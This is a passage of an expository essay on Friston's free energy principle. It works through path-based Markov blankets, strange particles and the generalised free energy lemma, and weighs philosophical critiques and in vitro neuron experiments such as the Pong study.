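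That calculation uses white noise, which is uncorrelated over time, but real disturbances such as wind and ocean waves are correlated from one moment to the next. Friston and colleagues therefore assume smooth fluctuations, which have derivatives of every order. They can then describe a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on at a single instant. These generalised coordinates give the coefficients of a Taylor series, so they determine the rest of the path for as long as the series converges. A whole path becomes one point in a larger space, and its surprisal is the surprisal of that point.

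In practice, Friston and colleagues drop all but the first derivative of the flow. Their equations are then exact for linear flows but accurate only over short times for nonlinear ones. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, described an extension of the theory to fluctuations with memory as less rigorous than the white-noise version. Da Costa, Da Costa and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of generalised coordinates for stochastic differential equations*, have since shown that the full method is exact if the flow and the fluctuations are both analytic (reproduced by a Taylor series) and approximate if they are only differentiable.

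### Why the derivation needs no steady state

A probability distribution over states usually changes with time. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues point out that a thing defined by such a distribution might exist for only an instant. Assuming a steady state avoids this problem, as does using a distribution over paths, which does not change because it already covers the whole period. The path version requires only that the flow stay the same during that period, so it can apply to a growing or ageing organism as long as the flow changes slowly relative to the period.

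Paths also repair a fault in the earlier derivation. In Biehl and colleagues' counterexample, internal and external states stayed correlated because both responded to the blanket's past, and a blanket path includes that past. To see why this is enough, suppose the fluctuations in the four kinds of state are independent, so that each kind adds its own term to the surprisal. External states directly influence only themselves and sensory states, so η appears only in the terms for η and s. Internal states directly influence only themselves and active states, so μ appears only in the terms for a and μ. No term contains both η and μ. For any given blanket path, the surprisal therefore splits in two:

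ℑ(η, μ | s, a) = ℑ(η | s, a) + ℑ(μ | s, a)

This means that internal and external paths are independent given the blanket path, provided that their starting points are too. (From here on, the four letters stand for paths.)

Da Costa calls a blanket over paths the proper way to define the boundary between a thing and everything else. When he wrote, it was still a conjecture that such a blanket also gives a blanket over states in large nonlinear systems. Pearson's test on reproducing spots covered only single moments, so it is not evidence against a blanket over paths.

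### From inert particles to strange ones

Friston and colleagues classify particles by whether they act, how noisy they are and how their actions affect their internal states.

An inert particle has no active states. Its most likely internal path behaves like a Bayesian filter, an algorithm that tracks a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. But its internal states affect nothing outside the particle, so nobody could observe whether the path behaves this way. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example.

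A conservative particle has active states and negligible fluctuations in its sensory, active and internal states, though the world around it can still be noisy. Friston and colleagues suggest that all large things may be conservative because their fluctuations average out, much as de Vries argued for agents made of many smaller agents. Receptors are noisy, but Friston and colleagues suggest treating sensory noise as a fast-changing part of the external world. This does not deal with noise in the brain or muscles.

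Without noise, the sensory path and the starting point determine the particle's active and internal paths, so the external path adds no information about them once we know the sensory path. It follows that the active and internal paths both minimise the ordinary variational free energy, F.

A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states do not directly influence its internal states. Its actions affect its internal states only through its senses, just as you learn where your arm moved by seeing and feeling it. The particle must therefore treat its own actions, along with the external world, as hidden causes of what it senses.

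| Kind of particle | Has active states | Noise in its own states | Action directly influences internal states | Internal paths encode beliefs about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | No | Allowed | Does not apply | External paths |
| Active and dissipative | Yes | Yes | Allowed | External paths |
| Conservative but not strange | Yes | Negligible | Yes | External paths |
| Strange | Yes | Negligible | No | External and active paths |

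### Where the beliefs come from

For every sensory path, a strange particle has one internal path of least action, μ*. Friston and colleagues define the belief that this path encodes as the exact posterior:

q(η, a) = p(η, a | s) when μ = μ*

The definition works only if the internal path contains enough information to pick out the right posterior. Suppose a simple eye has a left and a right receptor, but its internal state records only the total light. A lamp on the left and an equally bright lamp on the right then lead to the same internal path, so no rule could translate that path into the right belief about the lamp's position in both cases.

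To rule out such cases, Friston and colleagues assume that the map from sensory paths to internal paths is injective, meaning that different sensory paths always lead to different internal ones. The argument only needs a weaker condition, that any two sensory paths with the same internal path also have the same posterior. The simple eye meets this condition if the only hidden cause is the overall brightness of its surroundings. Brains also need the weaker condition, because many retinal images produce the same activity in the visual cortex. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) reports that this happens because the visual pathways compress signals from the retina.

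For linear flows, Da Costa and colleagues provide an exact test: any change in the blanket that leaves the expected internal state the same must also leave the expected external state the same. A system passes with probability one if the links between internal and blanket variables have random strengths and there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables. They proved this for states with a Gaussian distribution. Friston and colleagues extend it to paths, because paths also have a Gaussian distribution when the flow is linear. For a strange particle, the sensory path replaces the blanket, and the active path is inferred along with the external path.

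No such result covers nonlinear flows. Friston and colleagues expect many nonlinear systems to qualify, because the space of continuous paths has infinitely many dimensions and many maps between such spaces are injective. But many other such maps are not injective. Living things are nonlinear, so we don't yet know which of them have the required map.

Friston and colleagues also make the map part of the definition of a particle, so a system without the map does not count as a particle. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, instead define a particle as anything with a blanket over paths, and a *cognitive* particle as one whose internal paths also encode beliefs about the outside. This is clearer because it allows for things that persist without encoding beliefs.

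### The generalised free energy lemma

Friston and colleagues define generalised free energy in the same way as F, except that the particle's own action is now among the hidden causes. G is the average, under the belief q, of

ln q(η, a) + ℑ(η, a, s, μ)

The generative model behind the second term includes a prior over actions, which favours those with a low expected free energy. To see how G relates to evidence, split ℑ(η, a, s, μ) into ℑ(η, a | s, μ) and ℑ(s, μ). In a strange particle, the internal path depends only on the sensory path, so someone who knows s learns nothing more about η and a from μ. The posterior p(η, a | s, μ) is therefore the same as p(η, a | s), which gives:

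G(s, μ) = D[q(η, a) ‖ p(η, a | s)] + ℑ(s, μ)

According to the lemma, the internal path of least action minimises G for any given sensory path. It needs the following assumptions:

1. The flow stays the same over the period in question.
2. The fluctuations are smooth and Gaussian, their statistics do not change with time or with the state of the system, and they are independent across the four kinds of state.
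3. Internal and external states influence each other only through the blanket.
4. Fluctuations in the particle's sensory, active and internal states are negligible.
5. Active states do not directly influence internal states.
6. The internal path of least action determines the posterior over external and active paths.

The proof can be written as one line, where μ is any internal path:

G(s, μ) ≥ ℑ(s, μ) ≥ ℑ(s, μ*) = G(s, μ*)

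The inequality on the left holds because a divergence is never negative. The middle inequality holds because ℑ(s, μ) is the sum of ℑ(μ | s) and ℑ(s), and μ* is defined as the path with the lowest ℑ(μ | s). The equality on the right holds because Friston and colleagues define the belief encoded by μ* as the posterior, so the divergence is zero.

This avoids the counterexamples in which a belief tracked nothing, such as the four rooms with a belief fixed at 10, but only by definition. Assumption 6 and the definition of q already provide accurate beliefs, so the lemma does not explain how a particle comes to have them.

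"Minimise" also has an unusual meaning here. Friston and colleagues write the result as an equation of motion in which the internal path descends the gradient of G. But this gradient is zero on the path of least action, so the equation reduces to the path changing at the rate given by its own velocity. They acknowledge in a footnote that an earlier equation of the same form is tautological, and explain that it helps to connect the theory with Bayesian filters. A strange particle is therefore always at the minimum of G and never moves towards it. Only random fluctuations could produce internal paths with a higher G, and in a strange particle these fluctuations are negligible.

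### Which paths raise the evidence

Friston and colleagues write that choosing internal paths to minimise G "maximises the evidence afforded to the generative model by sensory paths". The proof does not support this if "evidence" means the probability of the sensory path. The surprisal in G has two parts:

ℑ(s, μ) = ℑ(μ | s) + ℑ(s)

For a given sensory path, choosing a different internal path can change ℑ(μ | s) but not ℑ(s), and only ℑ(s) measures the evidence. Perception had the same limit in the thermometer example. Friston and colleagues are right that G is an upper bound on surprisal and that the best internal path makes the bound tight, but a tight bound only lets us calculate the evidence and doesn't increase it.

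A particle can raise the evidence only by changing what it senses, and only its active paths can do this. Friston and colleagues note that these paths descend F, not G, as in any other conservative particle. But their result for F also compares paths for a given s, so it shows only that the particle's action is the most likely one given what it senses, not that the action raises the evidence. Whether the action leads to more probable sensations depends on how the world responds.

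As in the steady-state version, the evidence cannot rise on average, because the average surprisal of the sensory path is the entropy of p(s), which the equations of motion determine. We can say that an action raised the evidence only by comparing what the particle sensed with what it would have sensed otherwise, under the same model.

### An illustration with three numbers

A small static example can make this comparison. It is an illustration and not a model of a real strange particle, since it replaces each path with a single number and leaves out the surprisal of the internal path. Suppose an agent's model gives the external cause, η, and the agent's own action, a, independent Gaussian distributions with mean zero and variance one. The sensory value, s, is their sum plus noise of variance one. It follows that s has mean zero and variance three, and its surprisal is:

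ℑ(s) = ½ ln 6π + s²/6

Now suppose s = 3. By Bayes' rule, the posterior mean of each cause is s/3, or 1. Each has a variance of 2/3, and their covariance is −1/3, because if one were larger, the other would have to be smaller to give the same sum. Let the agent's belief have the right variances and covariance throughout, so that only its means can be wrong. If both means are off by an amount d, the divergence is 3d².

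| Situation | s | Mean beliefs about η and a | Divergence | Surprisal of s | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input arrives, beliefs unchanged | 3 | 0 and 0 | 3.00 | 2.97 | 5.97 |
| Beliefs updated | 3 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Action changes the input, beliefs lag behind | 0 | 1 and 1 | 3.00 | 1.47 | 4.47 |
| Beliefs catch up | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

Updating the beliefs halves G but leaves the surprisal of s at 2.97. Action lowers that surprisal by 1.5, which makes the new sensory value about 4.5 times as probable under the model as the old one. G rises briefly from 2.97 to 4.47 because the updated beliefs don't fit the new input. An agent that kept its original beliefs and acted at once would reduce G directly from 5.97 to 1.47 by making its prediction come true.

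An agent can increase the evidence for its model while its beliefs become less accurate. Suppose that η was 3 and the agent was doing nothing. To bring s down to 0, it must set a = −3. Its posterior now puts both causes at 0, so it is wrong by 3 about the world and by 3 about itself. Before acting, it was wrong by only 2 about the world and 1 about itself. Its new belief is still the correct inference from s = 0, given the model.

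The example also assumes the push without deriving it. F treats the action as known, and with an exact posterior for η, the push raises F from 4.43 to 8.93 because large actions are improbable under the model. Descent on F would produce the push only if the agent were likely, under the model, to push back against what it senses. A thermostat's model would have this feature, but the independent distributions used here do not.

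### Handwriting and visual search

To simulate a strange particle, Friston and colleagues let external and sensory states follow their own equations of motion, while active states descend F and internal states descend G. In these simulations the states actually descend, because a simulated agent can start with beliefs that do not fit its input and then improve them. Friston and colleagues illustrate the method with two simulations from earlier work.

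In one simulation, an agent with a jointed arm produces something like handwriting. Its model contains six hidden variables that become dominant one after another, following equations that ecologists use for competing species. Each variable corresponds to a place that attracts the agent's finger. The internal states predict what the agent would see and feel if its finger were being drawn from place to place, and the active states apply forces to the joints until the sensations match. The finger traces shapes like the letters "j" and "a". The agent's model represents the finger as moved by outside causes, and doesn't represent the agent as the writer.

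The researchers then removed the feedback from the joints but kept the visual input, as if the agent were watching someone else write. One of its internal variables responded to downstrokes but not upstrokes, both when the agent wrote and, after a slight delay, when it watched. Friston and colleagues compare this to mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same thing.

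In the other simulation, an agent looks at a picture of a face through a small moving window. Its three hypotheses are that the face is upright, upside down or rotated. After each eye movement it updates its beliefs over 16 steps of 12 milliseconds, then looks wherever it expects to learn most. It has no preferences, so only curiosity guides its gaze. Over eight eye movements it becomes more confident, correctly, that the face is upright. It also tends not to look straight back at where it has just looked, because there is little more to learn there. People show the same tendency, which psychologists call inhibition of return.

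These simulations show that the equations can generate organised behaviour from a suitable model. In the handwriting example, though, Friston and colleagues supplied the skill by writing the sequence of movements into the agent's prior beliefs. The visual search agent chooses informative input, which need not be probable. The researchers report both agents' movements and beliefs but do not measure whether acting raised the evidence for the agents' models.

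### The fish that does not know it swims

Friston and colleagues use an imagined fish to describe what it would be like to be a strange particle. An observer sees the fish searching for food, but the fish believes that the water happens to carry it along and deliver food to its mouth. It is unaware that it is the agent of its actions, even though its beliefs about how the world works cause those actions.

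*On Bayesian mechanics* stresses that "belief" in this literature means only a probability distribution, so the description of the fish depends on which variables the distribution covers. It covers the external and active paths, but not the internal path. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa conclude that a strange particle can never form a belief about how its internal paths affect its actions. To do so, it would need a further level of internal paths with beliefs about the level below. *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles* (Da Costa and Sandved-Smith, 2024) had already proposed this arrangement. Friston and colleagues themselves allow that a fish might learn which of its internal signals go with which sensations, and so become aware that it can control what happens.

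Strange particles are conservative, so their sensory path and starting point determine their active path exactly. The fish's posterior over its own movements therefore has no spread. The fish would be certain about how it moves, and right, without representing itself as the cause. "Inferring its own actions" is a generous description of this, because there is no uncertainty to resolve. The agent in the Gaussian example did have something to infer, since its model left its action uncertain, and it inferred that action incorrectly.

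### Can an agent manage without knowing what it did?

Many theories of movement assume that the brain keeps a copy of each motor command, known as an efference copy, and uses it to work out which sensations the body has caused. A strange particle has no such direct access to its own actions. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares simulated agents that have this access with agents that don't. Action-aware agents remember what they have done and plan only future actions. Action-unaware agents consider complete sequences of past and future actions, and use their observations to infer which sequence they have been following.

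In one task, the agents started in a T-shaped maze and had to reach the end of the left arm. Each attempt lasted four time steps and allowed three moves, so there were 64 possible sequences of moves. The agents could always tell where they were but had to learn what each action did. The researchers trained ten action-aware and ten action-unaware agents for 100 attempts each. The action-aware agents all failed their first six attempts, but from the 33rd they succeeded with only occasional lapses. The action-unaware agents all succeeded from the 36th attempt, though they made slightly more mistakes overall.

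In the other task, the agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one in four moves. Six of the 256 possible sequences of moves reached the goal. Across 180 attempts, the success rate reached 100% on the 37th attempt for action-aware agents and the 38th for action-unaware ones. It then fell below 50% on some attempts, with sharper drops among the action-unaware agents, before staying mostly above 60% from about the 60th attempt. Both types of agent came to rate some sequences that missed the goal as more probable than ones that reached it. The researchers leave the reasons for future work.

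According to the study, action-unaware agents can match action-aware ones but need much more computation. An action-aware agent updates one set of beliefs about the past, whereas an action-unaware agent needs a set for every sequence of actions it might have followed, up to 256 sets in the grid. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, which makes the method hard to use for longer tasks.

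The way these agents use evidence also fits the idea of self-evidencing. For each sequence of actions, they calculate a free energy that measures how badly that sequence explains what they have observed. In the maze, the sequence with the lowest free energy was usually the one they had actually followed, so their observations were evidence for a hypothesis about their own behaviour, as a strange particle's observations would be.

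But the tasks made this inference easy, because the agents always knew which square they were on and each action had a predictable effect. Once they had learned those effects, they could infer almost everything they had done from the squares they had visited. A fish in a current has a harder problem, because the same sensation of movement could come from its own swimming or from the water.

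## Whether agents infer or are only described as inferring

Friston and colleagues cite Hohwy's self-evidencing brain when they interpret their lemma, as if they had proved his claim, but they prove something different. Hohwy writes about brains and simpler systems that minimise prediction error, and he relies on neuroscience for the assumption that brains do this. The lemma applies to any strange particle, whatever its material, and such a particle might have no neurons or error signals. A brain might also minimise prediction error without being a strange particle, because its neurons are noisy or because branches of its motor neurons feed straight back to other nerve cells.

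In Hohwy's account, hypotheses compete to explain the input and one wins, as the burglar hypothesis does in the footprint story. The lemma instead gives a particle one belief for each sensory path. That belief is the whole posterior, which in the footprint story is 0.57 for the burglar, 0.29 for the hoaxer and 0.14 for anything else. No part of the particle has to think up these hypotheses or choose between them. Although the proof compares internal paths, a particle without noise follows only one.

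Hohwy also describes a process in which each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below and receives back only what the prediction missed. Repeated corrections improve the brain's hypotheses, but this takes time and can go wrong. The lemma involves no such correction, because the belief is the correct posterior by definition.

Friston and colleagues ask whether minimising free energy explains a particle's internal dynamics or only describes them. They answer that nobody can measure internal states, only the blanket, so an observer can say only that it "looks as if" the particle is inferring. This is a poor reason for caution, because better access would not settle the question. Friston and colleagues can read every variable inside their simulated agents, yet people can still disagree about whether those agents infer anything. Neuroscientists also learn a good deal about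 the inside of brains. In *Bayesian brain computing and the free-energy principle*, an interview by Lu (2024), Friston describes brain imaging as an indirect way of looking underneath the blanket.

### Which of Hohwy's conclusions the lemma supports

The lemma supports the evidentiary boundary, because the outside world affects a strange particle's internal path only through its senses. The particle's own actions are also outside the boundary, which fits Hohwy's view that the brain must infer what its body is doing.

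The lemma does not support Hohwy's scepticism. In his account, the brain has a model that may be badly wrong about what causes its input. The lemma instead uses the actual probabilities with which external paths, actions and sensations occur together, and defines the particle's belief as the posterior under those probabilities. If an evil demon produced the sensations, the demon's states would be the external states, and the particle's beliefs would be about the demon. A strange particle's belief may give low probability to what actually happens on a particular occasion, but the particle cannot be wrong about the kind of world it lives in.

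The lemma also does not determine where the boundary of the mind lies, because it assumes the division into internal, blanket and external states. It has no bearing on whether sensory input is evidence that the agent exists, because it involves no comparison between the agent's model and a rival model without an agent.

### A switch with the right beliefs

Defining beliefs in this way makes them very easy to come by. Suppose we connect a switch to the thermometer from the two-state model, so that it is up after a warm reading and down after a cold one. Since each reading puts the switch in a different position, we can define "up" and "down" as encoding the two posterior probabilities of a warm body, 0.98 and 0.53. (The switch is not a strange particle, because it has no active states, but the lemma assigns beliefs by the same step.)

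If we move the switch and its sensor to a population in which bodies are warm only half the time, the correct posteriors become 0.82 and 0.11, so by definition the switch now encodes these values. Its beliefs have changed although nothing inside it has. An agent that was really making inferences would have wrong beliefs until it learned that bodies there are warm less often.

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) make a general version of this complaint in *The Markov Blanket Trick*. They argue that the free energy principle merely extends Bayesian inference to every domain by drawing Markov blankets, and that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. The second charge fits the lemma closely, because the lemma assumes a map from internal paths to correct posteriors without deriving it. The first is too broad if it means that the mathematics fits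 any dynamics, since some systems fail the conditions, as shown by the counterexamples to the state-based argument and the simple eye whose internal state records only the total light. But among systems that meet the conditions, the description does not distinguish those that make inferences from those that merely respond differently to different inputs.

*One person's modus ponens (2022)*, a reply to Raja and colleagues, accepts that their argument is valid but rejects one of its premises, and maintains that later work on the principle answers their concerns. The path-based derivation answers some earlier objections because it needs no steady state, but it doesn't answer this one, because it uses the same step that gives the switch its beliefs.

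The switch example also suggests how to look for evidence of inference. If we change how often the hidden causes occur, an agent that infers them should respond as before until it has had enough experience to learn the new frequencies. Its response to the same input should then shift by about the amount Bayes' rule requires, whereas the switch's response would never change.

### Exact, or exact only in a vacuum

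Friston accepts that his papers are full of phrases such as "as if" and "appears to", but he does not regard them as hedges. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, he explains that "as if" stands for a mathematical equivalence. The same equations describe neural activity and belief updating, so we can read the activity either way. He compares this to describing the Moon, which an astronomer can treat as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, while someone planning a landing has to know about its craters. Each description suits a different scale, and he maintains that the inferential description is exact at the scale of whole populations of neurons.

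In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Kirchhoff argues that models of the mind describe an imaginary system, much as models in physics describe frictionless planes and ideal gases. He writes in the introduction that the brain does not literally compute or process information, and that neurons do not actually send messages. He nevertheless defends scientific realism, the view that science reasonably aims at true or approximately true descriptions of the world.

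In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff agrees that the description is exact at a suitable scale, but adds that the Moon is exactly a sphere only in a theoretical vacuum. He prefers a comparison with Galileo, who argued that a ball rolling down one side of a U-shaped hollow would rise to the same height on the other. Real balls lose height to friction and air resistance, so the law holds only in an idealised model. Kirchhoff does not think this discredits Galileo or Friston.

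Kirchhoff is right about the Moon, since astronomers who measure its distance to within centimetres have to allow for its uneven shape. Exactness also depends on which kind of inference we compare the neurons with. Friston told Lu that we can regard a population of neurons as performing exact inference approximately or approximate inference exactly. If we may choose the kind of inference to suit the neurons, an exact match is less impressive.

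One of the lemma's idealisations is that a particle's own states have negligible noise, but the result is still approximately true of a slightly noisy agent. Suppose that in the earlier example with three numbers, the agent's internal state encodes the mean of its belief, but noise shifts that mean by about 0.1 (one standard deviation). The average divergence from the true posterior is then 0.03 nats instead of zero, and it shrinks further with less noise.

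The definition of the belief is different, because nobody can reduce some quantity in the switch until "up" comes to mean 0.98. Wolfgang Stegemann makes a related point in a comment on Kirchhoff's introduction. He argues that physicists know what friction is before they set it to zero, whereas nobody can specify what neural representation would be before idealising it. He concludes that calling such terms idealisations hides a category mistake.

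Kirchhoff could reply that inference comes in degrees. A brain that adjusts to new frequencies nearly as Bayes' rule requires is closer to an ideal reasoner than one that adjusts too slowly, and a switch isn't close at all. This would make Kirchhoff's realism easier to defend, but the reply depends on how particular brains behave. Kirchhoff's own position seems harder to combine with realism. If "inference" has no counterpart in the brain, it isn't obvious what a model that describes the brain as inferring could be approximately true of.

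The philosopher Corey Maley raises a similar issue about computation. According to Kirchhoff's *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Maley thinks philosophers should work out what it would mean for a neural system to compute. Kirchhoff doubts this project will succeed, and distinguishes using computational models to study brains, which he considers legitimate, from claiming that brains literally compute. A theory of inference would also be useful, because Friston and Kirchhoff could then disagree about brains instead of about the word "exact".

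### The blanket around a burglar alarm

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, trace part of the disagreement to the Markov blanket. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with networks of variables. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

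They illustrate this with a house alarm that responds to movement. A burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause the movement, and a power surge can also set off the alarm. The blanket of the variable "movement" therefore consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Once we know all four, we can learn nothing more from the rest of the network about whether something moved. But nobody would call these four the physical edge of the movement. If we left the cat out of the model, the blanket would shrink to three variables, but the house and the cat would not change.

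Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets of this kind "Pearl blankets". They use "Friston blankets" for the real boundaries that the free energy literature places between an organism and its surroundings. They distinguish two research programmes in the same way. In "inference with a model", a scientist uses a probabilistic model to study a system, or an agent uses one to learn about its environment, and the blankets belong to the model. In "inference within a model", the system is itself a model of its environment, and a blanket marks where it ends. Only the second programme can settle philosophical questions such as where minds end. But it needs extra premises about the world, and they think its conclusions depend mostly on those premises rather than on the mathematics.

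Their distinction shows that Hohwy does not need much of the metaphysics. His account requires that the brain uses a generative model, and whether it does is a question for neuroscience. Only his argument that the mind is in the head requires a real boundary. The lemma belongs to the second programme, since it treats a particle as encoding beliefs simply because of how its paths relate to the rest of the world.

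In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson accuse Bruineberg and colleagues, among others, of concluding that free energy models are only instruments for prediction on the grounds that organisms do not literally have the models' properties. This conclusion does not follow, because realists can accept models that are approximately or partly true. Galileo's models, for example, contained real projectiles as well as imaginary frictionless planes.

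The fallacy is real, but avoiding it does not supply the missing premises. A wall can be approximately a Markov blanket, as a band of the surrounding field was for Pearson's reproducing spots. The wall would then be a real boundary in the statistical sense, but it would not follow that whatever is behind it makes inferences.

A different defence denies that the principle confuses the map with the territory. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, present the principle as a theory of inferences about inferences, in which a scientist models systems that themselves model their environment. If the territory contains maps, a good map of it will include them. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) adds that the principle is useful because it keeps track of how a model depends on the thing modelled,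 and suggests that this feature leads critics to suspect a confusion. The defence is sound for systems that do model their environment, but Raja and colleagues were asking whether a given system does so. The switch meets the formal requirement without doing anything we would ordinarily call modelling.

### A principle that no experiment could refute

Mel Andrews, a philosopher of science, thinks that both sides have misunderstood what kind of thing the principle is. According to Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, a scientific model combines a mathematical structure with a construal, which is an interpretation of what the structure represents. In 1910 Alfred Lotka wrote down a pair of equations for chemical reactions that speed themselves up. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish had flourished in the Adriatic when the First World War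 interrupted fishing. The structure was the same, but one model was about chemical concentrations and the other was about fish. (Friston and colleagues gave these equations yet another construal when they used them to generate simulated handwriting.)

Andrews proposes that "free energy principle" should name only the structure. It would then be a category mistake to ask whether the principle is true or to demand falsifiable predictions from it, just as it would be to ask for an experiment that could refute the equations shared by the chemicals and the fish. Andrews agrees with Friston that scientists can test only the models they build with the principle. On Andrews's view, building such a model means adding a construal to the structure. Andrews uses "reification" for mistaking part of a model for part of nature, such as treating variational free energy as a physical quantity.

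Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson object that the principle already comes with an interpretation, since its supporters use it to describe how organisms keep returning to the same states. They regard it as a generalised model, like a model of sexual reproduction that does not describe any particular species. But they agree that it represents a specific system only when combined with a process theory such as active inference, which proposes a mechanism.

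*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, an internet forum post, objects that the principle is an unfalsifiable tautology, though it notes that proved theorems are too. It does not make this objection to hypotheses about how particular brain circuits work, which may be true or false.

The reply that a principle is not meant to be falsified is therefore a good one. But a principle that no observation could count against gives no reason to expect one observation rather than another, and it cannot show that brains explain their input. Friston sometimes reasons as if it could. When Lu asked why he thinks that the brain performs Bayesian computing, he replied that the description applies to any self-organising system with a Markov blanket. That is no reason to think the description reveals more about brains than about the four rooms exchanging heat. He then gave a better reason, one that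 could turn out to be false: the brain's connections are sparse and hierarchical, as one would expect if they implemented a generative model with many levels.

### Neurons that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known attempt to test the theory on living neurons. The team, which included Friston, grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip that could stimulate and record them, and connected it to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The position and rate of electrical pulses carried information about the ball. Activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

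When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a brief, regular burst of stimulation rather than a reward in the usual sense. When the paddle missed, they received four seconds of stimulation at random places and times. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to make their input predictable, they should learn to avoid the random stimulation by hitting the ball.

The researchers analysed 399 sessions of 20 minutes each. Human neurons played in 138 of them and mouse neurons in 101, and the rest were controls, including sessions with no neurons and sessions with a simulated player. Both kinds of neurons kept the ball in play for longer in the last fifteen minutes of a session than in the first five, and the controls did not. In a further experiment, neurons did not improve if a miss led to silence or if the missed ball bounced back.

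The result shows that the feedback mattered, but not that its unpredictability did, because the stimulation after a miss was also stronger and lasted longer than the stimulation after a hit. A culture could improve without predicting anything. Suppose it can be wired in two ways, a good one that hits the ball 80% of the time and a bad one that hits it 20% of the time. The stimulation after each miss scrambles the wiring, so that it is equally likely to end up good or bad, while a hit leaves it alone. In the long run the wiring will be good 80% of the time. If the culture is equally likely to start with either wiring, its hit rate will rise from 50% to 68%.

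A better test would use the same strength, length and number of pulses for both kinds of feedback and vary only their predictability. A positive result would support the hypothesis that cultured neurons avoid unpredictable input, but it would not show that the neurons were gathering evidence for a model of themselves. It also would not test the free energy principle, which is compatible with either result.

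The paper's title caused more argument than its result. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Balci and colleagues (2023) objected, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, that the experiment did not justify calling the cultures intelligent or sentient. The cultures meet Kagan and colleagues' definition, but so would a thermostat that adjusts its own settings. Most people use "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not measure.

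In a follow-up study, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) compared the cultures with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms on a simplified Pong. The cultures did better when the algorithms were limited to as much experience as the neurons could get in real time. This is a striking result about how quickly neurons learn, but it does not favour an inferential explanation, because the study did not compare accounts of why they learn.

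### Predicting how a culture will learn

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing a model of inference. Cultures of rat cortical neurons received pulses through 32 electrodes, and two hidden sources, each either on or off, determined the pulses. Half of the electrodes followed the first source with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4, and the other half did the reverse. If each source is on half the time, a pulse from one electrode in the first group makes it 87.5% probable that the first source is on. An observer who combined the signals from all 32 electrodes could usually identify the state of both sources.

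In each of 100 sessions, the researchers stimulated the cultures once a second for 256 seconds, then let them rest. Some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second. The researchers then fitted a free energy model to the first ten sessions of each experiment and used it to predict how the culture's responses and connections would change over the other ninety. The predictions agreed with what happened, and the calculated free energy fell as the neurons learned.

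They also used drugs to make the cultures more or less excitable. In their model, a neuron's excitability encodes a prior belief about how often its source is on, so changing the excitability should impair the inference, and it did. This goes further than the lemma because the prior corresponds to a physical property of the culture that an experimenter can alter, whereas the switch had no such property.

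The free energy model can be restated without reference to beliefs. Isomura and colleagues rely on a mathematical result showing that, for a certain class of neural networks, the quantity that the network's activity and connections minimise is a variational free energy under some generative model. A neuroscientist could therefore describe the same network as neurons that strengthen their connections when they are active together, and make the same predictions without calling anything a prior. The experiment supports that network as a model of these cultures, but it cannot provide evidence for the inferential description over the plain one, since both predict the same data. The inferential description is useful as a guide to which property of the network to change and what effect the change should have.

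The experiment tests self-evidencing through learning but not through action. The cultures could not influence which pulses came next, so they could only adapt to their input. By learning how the sources produced the pulses, they could raise the evidence for the model that the researchers attributed to them. The Pong cultures may have raised theirs by changing their input, but Kagan and colleagues did not use a fitted generative model to predict how they would learn.

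An experiment could combine the two designs by fitting a generative model to a culture that controls some of its own input, and then changing how often the hidden sources are on. The model would predict how fast the culture's responses should shift and which actions the culture should take in the meantime. A rival network that learned only from the strength of stimulation would make different predictions, so the result could count against one of the two models.

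## Self-evidencing, selfhood and consciousness

Friston and colleagues think a strange particle has not only inference but also "a sense of selfhood: the 'I' that follows beliefs about 'my' actions", because it has beliefs about its own actions. But the same paper describes a fish that thinks the water carries it to its food, and a creature that doesn't know it is doing anything seems a poor candidate for having an "I".

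In the earlier example with three numbers, the agent's model gives the external cause and the agent's own action the same distribution, so we could swap their labels without changing the model. The agent would reach the same estimate if its action were instead a second gust of wind. It therefore has a belief about its action, but the belief doesn't represent the action as the agent's own. Similarly, someone can watch themselves on a shop's security screen and form beliefs about what they are doing without realising that they are the person on the screen.

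Friston and colleagues accept that an agent needs a deeper model to recognise itself as the author of its actions. They suggest that this model would include beliefs about how uncertain its other beliefs are. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* describes a different addition, a single cause at the top of the agent's model that represents the self and predicts input to several senses at once. When you clap, you see your hands meet, hear the sound and feel the impact, and one cause explains all three. But a barking dog also explains both a sight and a sound, so something else must distinguish the self from other causes.

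### Models that extend into the future

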